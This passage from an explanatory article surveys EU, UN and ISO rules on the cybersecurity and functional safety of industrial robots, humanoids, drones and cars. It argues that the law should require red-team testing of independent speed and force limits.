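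Under the draft, makers list everything a machine's safety depends on, estimate how likely an attack on it is, and choose a security level. The levels run from SRSL0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL3, for machines on which an attack is highly probable. Makers can instead follow IEC 62443, an established series of standards for industrial security. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, lists measures such as authenticating commands and starting only signed software. These measures are useful, but most of them are for keeping intruders out. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) notes that the standard does not cover the safety of the control systems.

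*Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from CECIMO, which represents machine-tool makers, proposed postponing the new cybersecurity duties to December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply. It argues that complying twice would be especially hard for small firms, which struggle to find security experts. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed any delay. In April the Commission said it did not foresee one, and in October IBF Solutions still gave 20 January 2027 as the start date.

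The rules for AI in machines will take longer. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The change will affect systems such as a camera that stops a robot when it detects a person.

### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

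The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. Makers must now report severe incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, within 24 hours according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A researcher's demonstration on their own robot does not count as active exploitation, so disclosures like those about the G1 would not by themselves trigger the reporting duty.

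The reporting duty also applies to products already on the market. The Act's other requirements generally don't apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). A robot sold next summer could therefore stay in use for a decade without having to meet the Act's design rules.

Those design rules require makers to provide a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks and to protect the availability of a product's essential functions, even after an incident. One could argue that a humanoid's balance is such a function and has to survive an attack on its Linux computer. But the Act does not prescribe how to do this, and makers choose measures based on their own risk assessment.

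### Cars need outside approval

Carmakers face a stricter procedure. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an approval authority has to certify the maker's system for managing cybersecurity, for at most three years at a time, and approve each vehicle type. The maker has to assess an official list of threats, which includes several of the attacks that researchers have carried out on real cars:

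| Threat | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| An intruder gains root access | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access |
| An intruder gets around the separation between networks, for example through an unprotected gateway | Best practice in system design and integration |
| Malicious messages inside the car, such as on the CAN bus | The maker "should" consider measures to detect them |
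| Malicious diagnostic messages | The vehicle checks that messages are genuine and unaltered |

In the second row, separation is something a car may already have, but no row requires it. The authority also tests a vehicle of each type, mainly to check that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. If those don't include an independent limit on steering, the authority need not check for one. It can still refuse approval, and makers must report at least once a year on new attacks and whether their protections still work. Makers of humanoid robots normally face no comparable check before sale.

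Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States does not use this approval system, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to build cybersecurity into a vehicle's development. Regulation 155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the standard and the regulation correspond closely. Many carmakers use the standard to prepare for approval, but it does not require any particular layout of computers.

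Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates against tampering, a protection the 2015 Jeep's microcontroller lacked. If an over-the-air update could be unsafe while the car is moving, the maker must also show how it prevents anyone from driving the car until the update finishes. That rule addresses the weakness behind the 2016 steering attack, although the researchers started their update through the diagnostic port rather than over the air.

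### What a performance level measures

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only where it affects a robot's safety. Public summaries mention no requirement to put safety functions on hardware that the main computer can't reach.

Robot makers more often advertise a performance level under ISO 13849. It rates how reliably a safety function, such as a speed limit, works when parts fail at random:

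| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, at least |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Engineers calculate the rate from how often the parts fail, whether a second channel can take over, how many failures the self-tests catch, and whether one cause, such as heat, could disable both channels. The standard also has rules for developing the software carefully. None of the inputs to the rate measures how hard the system is to break into.

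Suppose 10,000 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year, with a speed limit that only just reaches level d. The expected number of dangerous failures is

10⁻⁶ per hour × 10,000 × 4,000 hours = 40 a year.

These failures would occur at different times and places, and most would probably hurt nobody, because the limit matters only when something else also goes wrong. An intruder who finds a way to switch off the limit could do it on all 10,000 robots in one afternoon and order them to speed up at the same time, even though the rate of 10⁻⁶ would still be correct for the hardware.

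Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, an industrial arm that works without a fence and moves at up to 10 m/s, has 47 safety functions, all certified at level d. The certificate is good evidence that a failed part won't make the arm hit someone. A buyer who also worries about hackers would have to ask which computer runs those functions and who can change their settings.

### Robots that fall over without power

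Existing standards leave a gap for legged robots in factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not address industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 should fill that gap.

ISO lists *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft, a fairly early stage. Carole Franklin of the US automation association A3 told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and that publication is planned for around May 2028 (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026). Franklin pointed out that standards are not laws, but that makers have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification. The published scope covers all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, but does not mention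 attacks.

### Consumer robots and drones outside the rules

Many machines that people meet outside factories fall outside at least some of these rules:

- Robot vacuum cleaners are household appliances, which the Machinery Regulation excludes if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them.
- Humanoids for the home are outside both ISO 10218 and ISO 25785-1. Whether the Machinery Regulation applies may depend on whether they count as household appliances, which is debatable for a machine that can throw a punch.
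- Drones are outside ISO 25785-1. The Machinery Regulation excludes air transport, and other aviation products where EU aviation law covers the same safety requirements. That probably rules out parcel drones and may rule out camera drones.
- Robots designed specifically for armed forces or police are outside the Machinery Regulation. A police force that buys an ordinary Unitree Go2 is using a machine designed for general sale, so the exclusion would not cover it.

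The Cyber Resilience Act will close part of this gap. It should cover connected vacuum cleaners, home humanoids and most consumer drones, since the only aviation products it exempts are those that need certification. Until it applies, the EU's radio equipment rules require internet-connected products to protect networks, personal data and payments, but not to prevent a robot's arm from injuring people.

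China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December. Makers in the country produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that users could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. The report mentions no independent limit on how fast or hard the robot can move.

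### Should the law require separation?

The public dispute in Europe has been about dates. Hardly anyone in it seems to have argued for or against compulsory separation, though there is a reasonable case on each side.

A law that required a separate chip could keep manufacturers from using other designs, such as hypervisors, protected execution areas and perhaps safety islands, even if they performed well in tests. It would also be a poor fit for humanoid robots, because a small chip may not be able to keep one upright.

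A law that prescribes a design can force makers to use it even where it is impractical. The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires physical guards over certain moving parts. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, would allow alternatives where such guards are impractical, but France pointed out at the April meeting that this conflicts with the regulation. Some participants argued that guards should not be the only lawful solution. But the requirement also prevents makers from using a risk assessment to argue that their machines don't need guards.

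A maker can use a cybersecurity risk assessment to justify leaving out the independent limit. The assessment combines how severe an injury would be with how likely it is, and for attacks on robots the likelihood is mostly guesswork. Nobody has publicly documented an injury from such an attack, so a maker can in good faith enter a low figure and save money by omitting the limit. Bystanders, who have no part in choosing the figure, bear the consequences if it is wrong.

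A better rule would specify the result and let manufacturers choose the design. Testers would get root access to the main computer, as the HACMS red team did to the Little Bird's camera partition, and try to exceed the machine's stated speed and force limits or block its emergency stop. Any design that prevented both would pass. Such tests need skilled people, and a pass shows only that those particular testers failed. Few humanoids would probably pass today, so the rule would keep most of them behind barriers for now. That restriction seems acceptable for machines strong enough to injure someone, but the same test would be excessive for a vacuum cleaner.
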